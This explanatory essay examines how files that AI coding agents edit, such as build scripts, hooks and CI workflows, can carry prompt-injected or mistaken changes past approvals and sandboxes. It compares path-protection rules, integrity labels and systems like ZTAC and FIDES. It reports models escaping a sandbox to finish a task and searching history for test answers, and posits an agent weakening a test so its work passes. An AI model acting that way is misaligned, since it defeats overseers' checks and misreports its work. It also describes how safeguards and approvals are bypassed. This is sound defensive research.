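# Integrity labels for files that AI agents write and trusted tools later execute

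## How a file can carry an agent's influence past an approval

An integrity label is a mark on a piece of data that records how trustworthy the data's sources are. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s, and it now has a new use in AI coding agents. In a coding agent, a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Some of these files are instructions to other software. A build script, for instance, lists the steps for turning source code into a working program, and the build system carries out whatever the script contains, with all the rights of the person who started the build. So an agent that is allowed to edit a build script can influence what happens on the computer days after its session has ended. An integrity label on the script keeps a record of that influence until somebody has looked at the script.

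### The agent loop and its safeguards

A language model by itself only produces text. The software that turns the text into action is called the harness. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a command shell built for agents, describes the usual arrangement, called the agent loop. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command, the harness executes it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports about agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have.

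Harnesses limit what the model can do in this loop mainly through approvals and sandboxes. At an approval prompt, the harness shows the user the tool call it is about to make and waits for a yes or no. A user can avoid repeated prompts by granting a standing approval, a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Which calls need a prompt depends on the product. Three of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared asked by default before the built-in editing tool wrote to a file inside the project.

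A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a command while it runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Commands can read files and can write inside the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent can work freely within these limits. However, the build script is in the project folder, so a sandboxed command can change it.

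### One edit, one build, and the question in between

Suppose a developer maintains a small program with a public issue list. A stranger files an issue saying that the build fails on older machines and that changing a certain setting would help. The developer asks an agent to look into it. The agent reads the issue and edits the build script. The harness allows the edit, either because the developer approved it or because edits inside the project need no approval. Four days after the session ends, the developer runs the build while working on something else, and the build system executes the edited script. No harm results, because the stranger was honest and the setting was the right one.

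The developer approved the agent's change to this file in this project, then separately decided to build the program. No harness took part in the build, so typing the command was the only approval. Nobody asked whether text that a stranger helped to shape may run with the developer's full rights. The agent may have been limited to writing inside the project folder, without network access, but the build system can reach both the network and the developer's credentials. The edit therefore takes effect with more authority than the agent had when making it.

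*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure approval laundering and defines it as a case where the record of an approval correctly names the command but omits an effect of the workflow that the command starts. More broadly, an approval for one action ends up covering the effects of file contents that nobody approved. This can happen without an agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same workflow can arise when a person runs the command directly, and a careless colleague could have made the same edit. An agent probably adds volume, since in a single session it reads issues, web pages and package documentation, and writes files, faster than anyone follows.

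Like the build script, many other files contain code that a trusted tool (a program that runs with the user's authority) will execute later. Examples include version-control hooks, editor task files and shell start-up files. Kim and colleagues aimed 11 of their 19 test attacks at files of this sort.

It is also not rare for the files that an approved file depends on to change while the approved file stays the same. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined 20 public repositories, choosing in each a file that a reviewer might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and tracing which other files a run of it reads. Hossen then checked 5,251 commits, the recorded snapshots of a project's history. Of the 542 commits that changed the approved file or the files it reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of them were ordinary development with no attacker. The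 share ranged from 1 in 24 for generated workflows to 145 in 184 for deployments that use templates and settings files. Hossen selected the repositories because they split their instructions over several files, so the average is weak evidence about software in general. A standing approval that matches the text of a command does not refer to any file, so none of those 296 changes would have ended it.

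### Three ways a bad line gets into the script

If the agent's edit had been harmful, the stranger could have caused it. A language model receives the user's request and the text of the issue in the same conversation, so an outsider can plant instructions in the issue that steer the model away from its task, which is called prompt injection. The model could also have misunderstood the issue and written a clean-up step that removes too much. Or it could have been pursuing a goal that its user does not share, such as getting its work past the project's checks whether or not the work is sound.

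These categories are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour, in which the model understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would allow. The company wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Two months later, it reported that some Claude models had escaped a sandbox to finish a task and others had searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Classifying these cases as overeager behaviour or as the pursuit of a model's own goals is partly subjective.

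Among Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, 130 involved a model taking a wrong action, 56 involved a model not following explicit instructions, and 21 involved prompt injection, with some reports counted more than once. These counts don't measure how often each problem occurs, because people report the harm they notice and a successful injection is designed to escape notice. The cases in which the affected user never found out came from security researchers.

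The distinction matters because labels record sources. If the stranger's issue counts as an untrusted source, a script that the agent edits after reading it is labeled untrusted, whether or not the stranger was malicious. If the agent has read only the developer's own files, there is no outside source to record, even when the agent makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own. Kim and colleagues assume that the model is trusted. They note that stricter policies could also constrain the model's own errors and misconduct, but would also lead to more approval requests on harmless tasks.

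### Why prompts on commands leave the gap open

Showing the developer or the agent's user every command before it runs is not enough, because they cannot tell from a command's text what it will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the project contains a malicious dependency whose build script reads a private key and alters the user's shell configuration. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about checks on tool calls, which miss actions inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

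Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened after the command started, using six broad classes of effect such as file changes and network connections. Forty records omitted at least one class that occurred. Filling the gaps with general knowledge of what such commands do reduced the number to 17, and also reading the project's configuration before the run reduced it to 13. Thirty of the forty incomplete records came from small test set-ups. The other ten came from 11 runs on real public projects, and command knowledge and configuration together filled the gaps in all ten. The researchers could not establish the complete chain from a permission, through the exact files in place, to the effect for any of the forty. The study therefore shows that records were incomplete, but not how many decisions went wrong.

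Approval also depends on the user's attention. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the prompts accumulated. The approval rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were presumably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and also reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans are easier to judge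 than commands.

Anthropic's answer is a classifier, a second model that reviews tool calls in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and it has been the default on most of the company's plans since August 2026. It helps less with the build script. As Anthropic described the design in March, file edits inside the project skip the classifier because the developer can review them through version control. That is reasonable for source code that somebody will read before it ships, but a build script takes effect at the next build whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it in the same session, the classifier has instructions to judge the script's contents. It does not review the developer's own build four days later, because that build is not a tool call.

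Zhang and colleagues prove that even a tireless reviewer can't reliably distinguish a harmful build from a safe one if the available information is the same for both. Let *I* be everything on which a decision can depend, and let *F* be any rule, possibly randomized, that turns *I* into a decision. Suppose the developer would want a build with the original script to run and a build with a harmful edit to wait. If the reviewer sees only the command, then *I*₁ = *I*₂, hence *F*(*I*₁) = *F*(*I*₂), and no rule can be certain to get both right. It can stop every build, let every build run, or split its errors between the two cases. Avoiding this limit requires adding something to *I* that differs between the cases.

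Zhang and colleagues add a list of predicted effects. The list helps when an edit introduces a new kind of effect, but a build that normally writes files and downloads packages falls into the same broad classes before and after a bad edit. A label on the script would also show whether untrusted text had a chance to influence it, without anyone having to predict what the script will do. The label cannot distinguish a harmful suggestion from a harmless one.

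### Integrity, and the arithmetic of trust

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who may read data, from integrity, which concerns who may have influenced it. For example, anyone may read the build script of an open-source program, so it has no confidentiality to protect, but its integrity matters a great deal.

The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U, where ⊑ can be read as "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but a place that accepts only T must refuse U. Trusted sits below untrusted, just as public sits below secret in confidentiality labels, because data with a higher label may go to fewer places.

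When a program combines data from several sources, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at or above all of them. With two labels there is not much to compute:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted, however much trusted material is combined with it. In the story, the old script is T, the developer's request is T and the stranger's issue is U, so the edited script is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. If the developer has decided that builds may use only T scripts, the software checks whether U ⊑ T. This is false, so it holds the build and prompts the developer with the question that nobody asked in the story. If the agent had worked only from the developer's own notes, the script would have stayed T and the build would have run without a pause.

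Confidentiality labels can work the same way, with sets of readers in place of T and U. In an example from Kim and colleagues, users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

The join is deliberately cautious, so the edited script becomes U even if the agent read the issue but wrote the same line it would have written without it. Because of this over-tainting, the developer has to answer needless questions, and more of them as the agent reads more. Most of the practical work is in reducing these questions without losing the guarantee, which depends on how finely the software tracks labels through commands, files and sessions.

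The structure goes back to Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976. Denning described a system by its storage objects (files or single program variables), its processes, a set of security classes, an operator that combines two classes, and a relation that sets which class may flow to which. If the classes form a lattice, any two of them have a least upper bound, so software can work out a result's label from the labels of its inputs and check a flow by comparing two labels. The software doesn't need to understand the computation in between, which makes the lattice model attractive for language models, whose computations nobody can follow line by line.

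Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, took the ordered levels that earlier military models had used to protect secrets and applied them to integrity. It offered three policies. Under strict integrity, a process may not read data less trusted than itself, so an agent with the right to edit the build script could not open the stranger's issue. The ring policy lets a process read anything and restricts only what it may write, so the agent could read the issue and still edit the script, which leaves the gap open. Under the low-water-mark policy, a process's level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read, so the agent could read the issue but could not then change a trusted script.

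Integrity labels for agents mostly resemble the low-water mark policy. Kim and colleagues name LOMAC, a system from 2000 that brought the policy to ordinary operating systems, as a close relative of their own shell. Under this policy, a process that reads widely soon drops to the lowest integrity level. That has always been a weakness, and a coding agent reads more widely than almost any earlier program.

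## Listing the files that tools execute, and protecting them by path

A developer who wants to protect files like the build script must first identify them. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, advises developers in its *Workspace trust* guidance to treat a sandboxed agent's changes like those proposed by an untrusted contributor. It recommends reviewing certain files before committing, building or even opening the project in an editor, because each of these actions can execute code. By default, the agent edits the developer's own copy of the project, so its changes are on the developer's computer immediately.

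### An inventory

The table below extends Docker's list, and a few of its entries need explaining. A version-control hook is a small program that the version-control client runs automatically, for example at each commit. A CI (continuous integration) workflow lists the steps a build server runs when somebody uploads a change. A virtual environment is a folder with a separate Python interpreter and packages for one project. An ordinary diff is the line-by-line comparison that git, the most widely used version-control client, prints by default.

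| Kind of file | Tool that acts on it | When | With whose authority | Does an ordinary diff show a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build definitions | Build system | At the next build | The developer's or the build server's | Yes |
| Package install scripts | Package manager | When somebody installs or updates packages | The developer's or the build server's | Yes in the project's own package file, usually no in downloaded packages |
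| Version-control hooks | Version-control client | At a commit, a push and some other actions | The developer's | No for hooks in git's own folder |
| Version-control settings | Version-control client | During many everyday commands | The developer's | No for settings in git's own folder |
| Environment files | Shell, or the program that reads them | On entering the project folder or starting the program | The developer's | Often no, because projects exclude files that hold secrets |
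| Shell start-up files | Shell | When a new terminal opens | The developer's | No, they are outside the project |
| Editor tasks | Editor | When somebody opens the project or starts a task | The developer's | Yes, unless the project excludes the editor's folder |
| Virtual-environment interpreters | Editor, test runner | When the editor finds the environment, or at the next run | The developer's | Usually no, because projects exclude the folder |
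| Tests and test configuration | Test runner | At the next test run | The developer's or the build server's | Yes |
| CI workflows | Build server | After a push or another event | The build server's, often with deployment credentials | Yes |
| The agent's own settings | Harness | At the start of a session or around a tool call | The developer's | Yes for shared project settings, no for personal ones |

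A "yes" in the last column applies only to files that git already tracks. If the agent creates a new workflow or editor task, `git status` lists the file, but an ordinary diff omits it until somebody adds it to the project. Hooks in git's own folder appear in neither, and Docker tells developers to inspect that folder separately. Putting the agent on a separate branch does not help, because the agent can still access the whole repository.

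A tool's authority depends on who starts it. A changed test file runs with only the agent's limited rights when the agent runs the tests, but with the developer's rights when the developer runs them. The agent's own settings are an exception, because they can take effect with full rights during the session. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the hooks that Claude Code runs around tool calls have the user's full access even when the agent's commands are sandboxed.

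### Code, references to programs, and plain settings

Build scripts, hooks, tests and interpreters are code. To judge one of these files, a reviewer has to read it and whatever it calls.

An editor task or agent hook setting may be a single line that names a program to run. Somebody can replace the program without changing that line, so a reviewer has to look at both, as with the deployment workflows that Hossen examined.

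Other files only change how a program behaves. They specify compiler options, which tests to run, and where a package manager downloads packages from. They can still do damage. Skipping a failing test makes broken work look finished, and changing the download address affects which code the developer will run after the next install.

A file's appearance often doesn't show which of these descriptions fits. Many test runners accept a configuration file that is a program. The files that Anthropic protects in Claude Code include the settings of a text-search tool and of a Python type checker, and neither looks like code. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for each file, but such settings can probably cause the tool to start another program. Whoever lists the files therefore has to know how the tools work, and a project that adopts a new tool has to extend the list.

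### Refusing or questioning a write

The simplest defence is for the harness to keep the inventory as a list of paths and check each write against it. If the path matches, the harness refuses the write or asks someone whether to allow it. The rule applies whatever the agent has read, so it also covers the model's own mistakes and goals, which a label based on outside sources would miss. It needs no labels, so nothing is carried from one file to another and over-tainting cannot occur. However, the rule treats harmless and harmful edits to a listed file the same way.

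A rule that protects files by path has to cover both ways an agent can change a file. The agent can use the harness's editing tool, which receives the path, or it can run a command that writes the file. The operating system has to enforce the rule on commands, because a command's text doesn't reliably show which files it will change.

Claude Code protects a fairly long list of paths, including git's folder and settings, hook managers, the settings folders of common editors, shell start-up files, one kind of environment file, the settings of several package managers and build tools, and Claude Code's own configuration. Anthropic exempts the agent's memory files in that configuration from this protection. These files are notes that later sessions read. Nobody executes them, but they can carry an outsider's text from one session into the next.

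According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission mode determines what happens to a write. The user gets a prompt in Manual mode and in the mode that automatically accepts ordinary edits. A mode for unattended runs refuses the write, and a mode that skips all checks allows it. In auto mode, the default, the classifier reviews the write, though it does not review other edits inside the project. A user's standing approval cannot bypass that review.

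For most users, then, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow an edit to a hook. Claude Code leaves the results of earlier tool calls out of what it sends the classifier, so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot manipulate the classifier directly. The classifier therefore receives the developer's request and the proposed edit, but not the stranger's issue that may have shaped the edit.

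The command sandbox protects files more firmly, because the operating system blocks sandboxed commands from writing to protected paths. However, Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default, and it does not cover the editing tool. When the sandbox is off, the user or the classifier has to judge from a command's text whether it will change a protected file.

The default list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was much shorter in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists git's own folder and two agent configuration folders, which the sandbox makes read-only along with everything in them. If git's folder is only a pointer to another location, the sandbox protects that location too. The protection is narrower than Claude Code's, but the operating system enforces it on sandboxed commands by default, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment in the moment.

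Users can add their own paths. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents a beta feature, has an example in which the project is writable but the settings for its development container are read-only. OpenAI also advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package-manager hooks and shell start-up files as sensitive, because tools can later execute them outside the sandbox. Build steps remain writable by default, so users have to act on this advice themselves.

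### ZTAC: deciding on the file behind the name

Path rules can fail even when every file that needs protection is on the list, because one file can have several paths. A symbolic link, for example, is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. If a harness checks only the link's path, it can approve a write that changes a protected file. Claude Code checks for this case, and in auto mode it asks the user when a harmless-looking path leads to a protected one.

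Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many exploits against coding agents happen because a check approves a name and a later step resolves that name to a different object. The same mismatch occurs with commands, whose options can change what an approved program does, and with folders that a tool recognizes by their contents.

Commey's answer is a system for macOS called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), published in October 2026. Commey assumes the worst case, in which an attacker already controls the model and the agent's own software and has planted files in the project. ZTAC confines the agent to a cell, a sandbox in which it cannot read the contents of project files, start other programs or use the network. The agent can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that carries out the permitted ones. The broker handles a request to write a file in six stages:

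1. It authenticates the request by checking the cell's digital signature and rejecting copies of earlier requests.
2. It resolves the path, following links as the operating system would, and refuses a result outside the project.
3. It compares the resolved path with its rules, ignoring the difference between capital and small letters.
4. If a rule requires approval, it holds the request for a reviewer, whose approval covers only the object shown.
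5. It opens the project folder and walks to the target one folder at a time, stopping if it meets a link. It then replaces the file there.
6. It records the outcome in a signed log, which already contains a record of the authorization from before the write.

The walk in stage 5 is necessary because another program could replace a folder with a link after the check. Carrying out the request by name would then reopen the gap that stage 2 closed.

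The default policy has 26 path rules. The broker applies the first rule that matches a path and allows any path that matches none. Reading or writing files that likely contain credentials requires approval. So does writing shell scripts, CI workflows, certain version-control settings, and the configuration folders of editors and agents. The broker refuses every direct write to git's own folder. Git can write there, but it runs with hooks turned off and only some of its commands available, several of which need approval.

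Git treats a directory with any name as a repository if it contains certain files, and then uses the settings in that directory. Editors recognize a virtual environment in a similar way and may run its interpreter. A rule that covers only the usual directory name would miss a copy with another name. Some of ZTAC's rules therefore cover a file that git requires in a repository and the files that editors use to recognize a virtual environment. Writing any of these files requires approval, wherever it is in the project.

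Programs that the broker starts could bypass these rules by writing files themselves, so the broker applies the rules to each program through a sandbox. Nobody can answer a prompt in the middle of a system call, so the sandbox blocks anything the broker would have held for review. In a test without the sandbox's path rules, seven more attacks succeeded, three of which planted a file for another tool to execute.

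Setting the three products' default rules beside the inventory shows where they differ:

| Kind of file | Claude Code | Codex, mid-2026 | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build definitions | Some build-tool settings, not the main build file | Not listed | Shell scripts only |
| Package install scripts | Package-manager settings, not the project's package file | Not listed | Shell scripts only |
| Version-control hooks and settings | Listed | Git's own folder | Listed |
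| Environment files | One kind | Not listed | Listed |
| Editor tasks | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Virtual-environment interpreters | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Tests and test configuration | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| CI workflows | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| The agent's own settings | Listed, with exceptions | Listed | Settings of two common agents |

Claude Code has a different safeguard for CI workflows. In auto mode, its classifier blocks a commit or push if the change would send secrets to a new destination when the workflow runs. None of the three products protects the main build file, the source code or the tests.

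### How well ZTAC contained attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents, and a check for each that looks at what happened rather than at the broker's answer. In eight of the attacks, the agent leaves a file for a tool outside the cell to execute later. For some of these, the check runs the tool afterwards, as a developer would. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it only confirms that the harmful content is in the file that the tool would read. Commey compared ZTAC with a simple allowlist of tools, commands and hosts, and with the same allowlist plus the kind of command sandbox that deployed agents use.

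| Outcome | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 74 | 66 | 56 | 2, with 14 held for review |
| Successful attacks through files left for other tools, out of 8 | 8 | 8 | 0, with 5 held for review |
| Successful replays of disclosed incidents, out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 0, with 3 held for review |
| Harmless operations completed, out of 46 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
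| Harmless workflows completed, out of 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The result for attacks that leave files for other tools is the most relevant to the build script. The command sandbox stopped none of these eight attacks, because it allows writes anywhere in the project and doesn't control what the developer runs afterwards. Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC hid a secret in messages to an address that the policy allowed. They breached confidentiality, and no rule about writing files would have prevented them.

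The gap between 56 and 2 successful attacks probably overstates ZTAC's advantage over current products. Twenty-one of the attacks forge requests, misuse approvals or have the agent's own software act directly, without going through any tool. The command sandbox in the comparison has no defence against these, and all 21 succeeded. Of the other 53 attacks, 35 succeeded against the allowlist and sandbox, and 2 against ZTAC. The sandbox also had no protected paths, although Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes do. Commey notes that it approximates deployed sandboxes and that the replays did not run the affected products.

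The 14 attacks held for review count as contained because the simulated reviewer did not respond to them. If a real reviewer had approved them all, ZTAC would have failed to contain 16 of the 74 attacks, including five of the eight that leave a file behind. This is a serious possibility because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. ZTAC improves the reviewer's chances by showing the file that will change instead of the name the agent used, but Commey did not test whether reviewers then decide better.

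Path rules are also difficult to get right. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself, seven of which were mismatches between a name and an object. In one case, the rules protected a folder's contents but not its name. Commey fixed all eight, but reports that extending the set of attacks kept revealing new aliases.

ZTAC could not complete some harmless tasks that are part of ordinary development. It failed on three operations: starting a second program from a Python script, creating a virtual environment, and reading an environment file from Python. The workflows that failed were a build that starts other programs, the setup of a virtual environment, and a commit that gathers all edited files in one step. ZTAC forbids the programs it starts from starting others, but most real build systems constantly start other programs. An agent in ZTAC could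 edit the build script in the story but might not be able to check that the build works. Commey tested one small Python project with scripted requests and no actual agent, so the share of real work that would fail is unknown.

Moving the design to Linux would also take work. Commey considers confining the agent with Landlock, a Linux mechanism that grants access to whole folders and cannot exclude particular files inside them. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the project that omits the protected files, but has not built it.

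### Which files a list can protect

A list works best for files that an agent seldom has a reason to change. Hooks, version-control settings, editor tasks, shell start-up files and the agent's own settings mostly fit this description. If the harness wrongly refuses a write to one of them, the developer can make the change by hand, which should only be necessary occasionally. For these files, path rules are probably a better first defence than labels, if the harness resolves path names correctly and applies the rules to commands as well as to the editing tool.

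Virtual environments are harder to protect because agents often create them for good reasons, so a rule that protects the interpreter interrupts useful work. CI workflows often call scripts elsewhere in the project, and protecting the workflow file doesn't protect those scripts.

The build script cannot be on a list of forbidden files, because the developer asked the agent to repair the build and refusing the write would make that impossible. Asking about every write would mean asking the developer to approve an edit they had just requested, and their approval would not show what part the stranger had in it. Commey reaches the same conclusion about build files and tests, which run when the developer next builds and can be judged only by reviewing the change.

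The same is true of source code. A test run executes much of the project's source, so a list of everything that tools execute would eventually contain most of the project. Custom profiles in Codex let a developer instead make the whole project read-only except for the source folder. This would protect the settings of tools that nobody had thought of, but the agent could still write code that the next build or test run executes.

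Stricter lists also produce more approval requests, which use up the attention reviewers need to judge each one. ZTAC needed 8 approvals for the 46 harmless operations, about one in six. Commey deliberately included sensitive operations, so this rate is not an estimate for a normal working day, but adding every build file and test to the rules would raise it in any project.

Path rules also leave no record on a file after somebody allows a write to it, so the build system has nothing to check four days later. For files that must stay writable, the decision to run them has to depend on where their content came from, and the software has to keep that information until they run.

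## Deciding which of an agent's writes count as untrusted

Before a harness can label the build script, someone has to decide which of the agent's writes get the label U. An authorship label marks everything the agent writes as U. An influence label marks a file as U only if the agent read untrusted data before writing it.

### Authorship and influence

The build script in the story is labeled U whether the label is based on influence or authorship. The two labels differ if the agent works only from the developer's own notes. The influence label is then T, so the build runs at once, but the authorship label is still U, so the build waits until somebody has looked at the script. That check is useful if the agent misunderstood the notes, though it delays the build needlessly when the edit is sound.

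| What happened before the build | Authorship label | Influence label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the stranger's issue and made a sound edit | U | U |
| The agent followed instructions planted in the issue | U | U |
| The agent worked from the developer's notes and made a sound edit | U | T |
| The agent misunderstood the developer's notes | U | T |
| The agent weakened a test so that its own work would pass | U | T |
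| The developer copied the stranger's advice by hand | T | T |

Only an authorship label covers the agent's own mistakes and bad aims. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that these mistakes can do as much harm as an attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about bringing the same research into the company's products, advises designers to assume that a model's mistake can do anything a user's request can do. Yet both describe policies based on influence labels, which allow an action if everything that influenced it is trusted, so a mistake in a session without outside text passes the check.

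*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access to the agent. An external attacker can only plant text where the agent may find it, a user-level attacker controls part of what the user types or pastes, and an internal attacker has tampered with the model or its memory. The policies use influence labels to target the external attacker. These labels can miss a model with a hidden backdoor, which can misbehave even in a session where every input is T.

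An authorship label is also much easier to assign correctly, because the harness only has to track which programs the agent started, not judge whether web pages or issues can be trusted. But in a project where an agent writes most of the code, nearly every file is labeled U until somebody reviews it, so the reviewer can't use the label to find the few edits that an outsider might have influenced.

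Software can switch between influence labels and authorship labels by changing one setting. The command shell that Kim and colleagues built for agents joins the label of the agent's context into the label of every file a command writes. Their example configuration starts the context at T (trusted), which gives an influence label. Starting it at U (untrusted) would give an authorship label, because any join that includes U is U.

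For build scripts and tests, the safer default is probably to treat every file the agent writes as untrusted, whether or not untrusted input influenced it. In Zhong and colleagues' incident reports, wrong actions by the model were far more common than prompt injections, although such reports may undercount injections. Recording whether untrusted input influenced a file is still useful because it helps a reviewer decide which files to read first.

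### Starting labels

An influence label is a join of other labels, so somebody has to choose the initial labels. The published examples differ in how they label some common sources.

| Source | Starting label | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files already in the project | U in Kim and colleagues' example configuration, T in Microsoft's example agent | U marks the developer's own code as suspect, and T covers any outside code that somebody copied in earlier |
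| Files and issues fetched through GitHub's server for agents | U from public repositories, T from private ones | An open-source developer's own files become U, while outside text that a colleague pastes into a private issue stays T |
| Package registries | T in Kim and colleagues' example configuration | A malicious package gets the same label as a well-known one |
| Web pages | U | Official documentation gets the same label as a stranger's page |
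| The user's prompt | T | The prompt may contain text that the user pasted from elsewhere |

The same build script can be labeled trusted when the agent opens it on disk and untrusted when the agent fetches it from a public repository.

If the stranger's issue is wrongly labeled T, the edited script is also T, the build runs without warning, and no later join can recover the missing information. People notice a wrong U because somebody has to answer the questions it causes, but it spreads. An agent has to open a project's files before it can do anything useful, so if existing files start as U, the context becomes U almost immediately, and so does everything the agent writes. The influence label then produces the same results as an authorship label, but with far more complexity.

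Kim and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by choosing file labels to suit each task. For Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, they initially labeled all the task files T. A developer could similarly mark a project's existing contents as trusted when first using the labels, but any harmful line already in the project would then be trusted too.

Package registries are harder to label. Builds and installs contact them constantly, so starting them as untrusted (U) would make most working sessions U. Starting them as trusted (T) would mean trusting code from anyone who can publish a package. If a model then misremembered a package's name in an otherwise clean session, the files it installed would be labeled T. Kim and colleagues' shell gives one label to everything from a network address, so it cannot treat two packages from the same registry differently.

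The choice of which writes count as untrusted has a large effect on what an agent can finish alone. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, where nobody was available to approve anything, the agent completed all 18 runs of office and programming tasks that needed only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data. Most of the failures came from blocked network requests and calls to outside services, so the gap is weak evidence about file writes in particular.

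Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, treats tool results from unlabeled sources as untrusted. Erring this way is sensible, provided that somebody then labels the tools the agent uses most. Otherwise, the agent's context is untrusted from the first tool call.

### More than two levels

With only T and U, a project has to make one choice between authorship and influence that applies to every use of a file. More labels would let it choose when a tool is about to use the file. A project could have three: R for content that the developer wrote or reviewed, A for content that the agent wrote from such material, and O for content that an outsider may have influenced. With the order R ⊑ A ⊑ O, the join of two labels is the higher one. The build script in the story would be O, or A if the agent had worked from the developer's notes instead. The developer could let test builds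 use files labeled R or A and require R for a deployment.

This order assumes that an outsider's influence is worse than the agent's own errors. A developer who mainly distrusts the model might disagree. Costa and colleagues describe a scheme that needs no such ranking, in which an integrity label is the set of everyone who may have contributed to the data and the join is the union of the sets. With the developer left out, because everyone trusts the developer here, two possible contributors give four labels:

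- ∅ for the developer's own work
- {outsider} for a library copied from elsewhere
- {agent} for a script that the agent wrote from the developer's notes
- {agent, outsider} for the script in the story

The harness would label the context {agent} at the start and add {outsider} when the agent reads outside text. An authorship policy would hold every file whose set contains the agent, and an influence policy would hold every file whose set contains an outsider. One stored label could serve both policies, and an approval prompt could show which policy applied. Removing an entry from the set after a review would be an endorsement.

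Kim and colleagues' shell accepts custom labels like these if the user supplies the order, the join and a highest label. But their experiments used only T and U for integrity, so the practical benefit of a finer scale is unknown.

### Why the context label soon becomes untrusted

To work out an influence label, the harness has to determine how the labels on a language model's input apply to its output. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often show that one variable never affects another. But a language model computes each piece of its output from all the text before it, so any part of the input may affect any part of the output.

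The cautious solution is a context label, the join of the labels of everything the model has read in the session. After *n* messages with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the context label is ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, and every tool call the model makes gets this label. Suppose that the developer in the story continues the session after the build script is repaired:

| Step | Label of the new text | Context label |
|---|---|---|
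| The developer asks for a repair | T | T |
| The agent opens the build script | T | T |
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | U | U |
| The agent edits the build script | | U |
| The developer asks for an unrelated change to a test | T | U |
| The agent edits the test | | U |

The test is labeled untrusted (U) even though the issue had nothing to do with it. As under Biba's low-water-mark policy, once an agent reads one untrusted item, everything it writes for the rest of the session is U. If each item the agent reads has an independent probability *q* of being untrusted, the context is still trusted (T) after *n* items with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 13% when *q* is 2% and *n* is 100. Real reads are not independent, but a session of several hundred rounds that includes any web search or public issue will probably end as U. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls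 this taint explosion.

The easiest remedy is to start a new session for each task, but this doesn't help within a task. For example, an agent fixing a bug that a stranger reported has the stranger's report in its context from the start.

### FIDES: keeping untrusted text out of the conversation

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets an agent handle untrusted data without showing it to the main model. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. FIDES works as follows:

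1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field. For the issue, the number might be T and the description U.
2. FIDES compares each field's label with the context label. If adding the field would raise the context label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and puts only the variable's name into the conversation.
3. The main model chooses the next tool call from what it can see. It may use the variable's name as an argument, and FIDES inserts the stored value, with its own label, before the call runs.
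4. If the task requires interpreting the value, the main model sends a question about the variable to the second model. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, labeled with the join of the context label and the labels of the variables in the question.
5. If the main model has to see the value itself, it can open the variable. The value's label then joins the context label.
6. Before each tool call, a policy check compares the labels of the call and its arguments with what the tool accepts.

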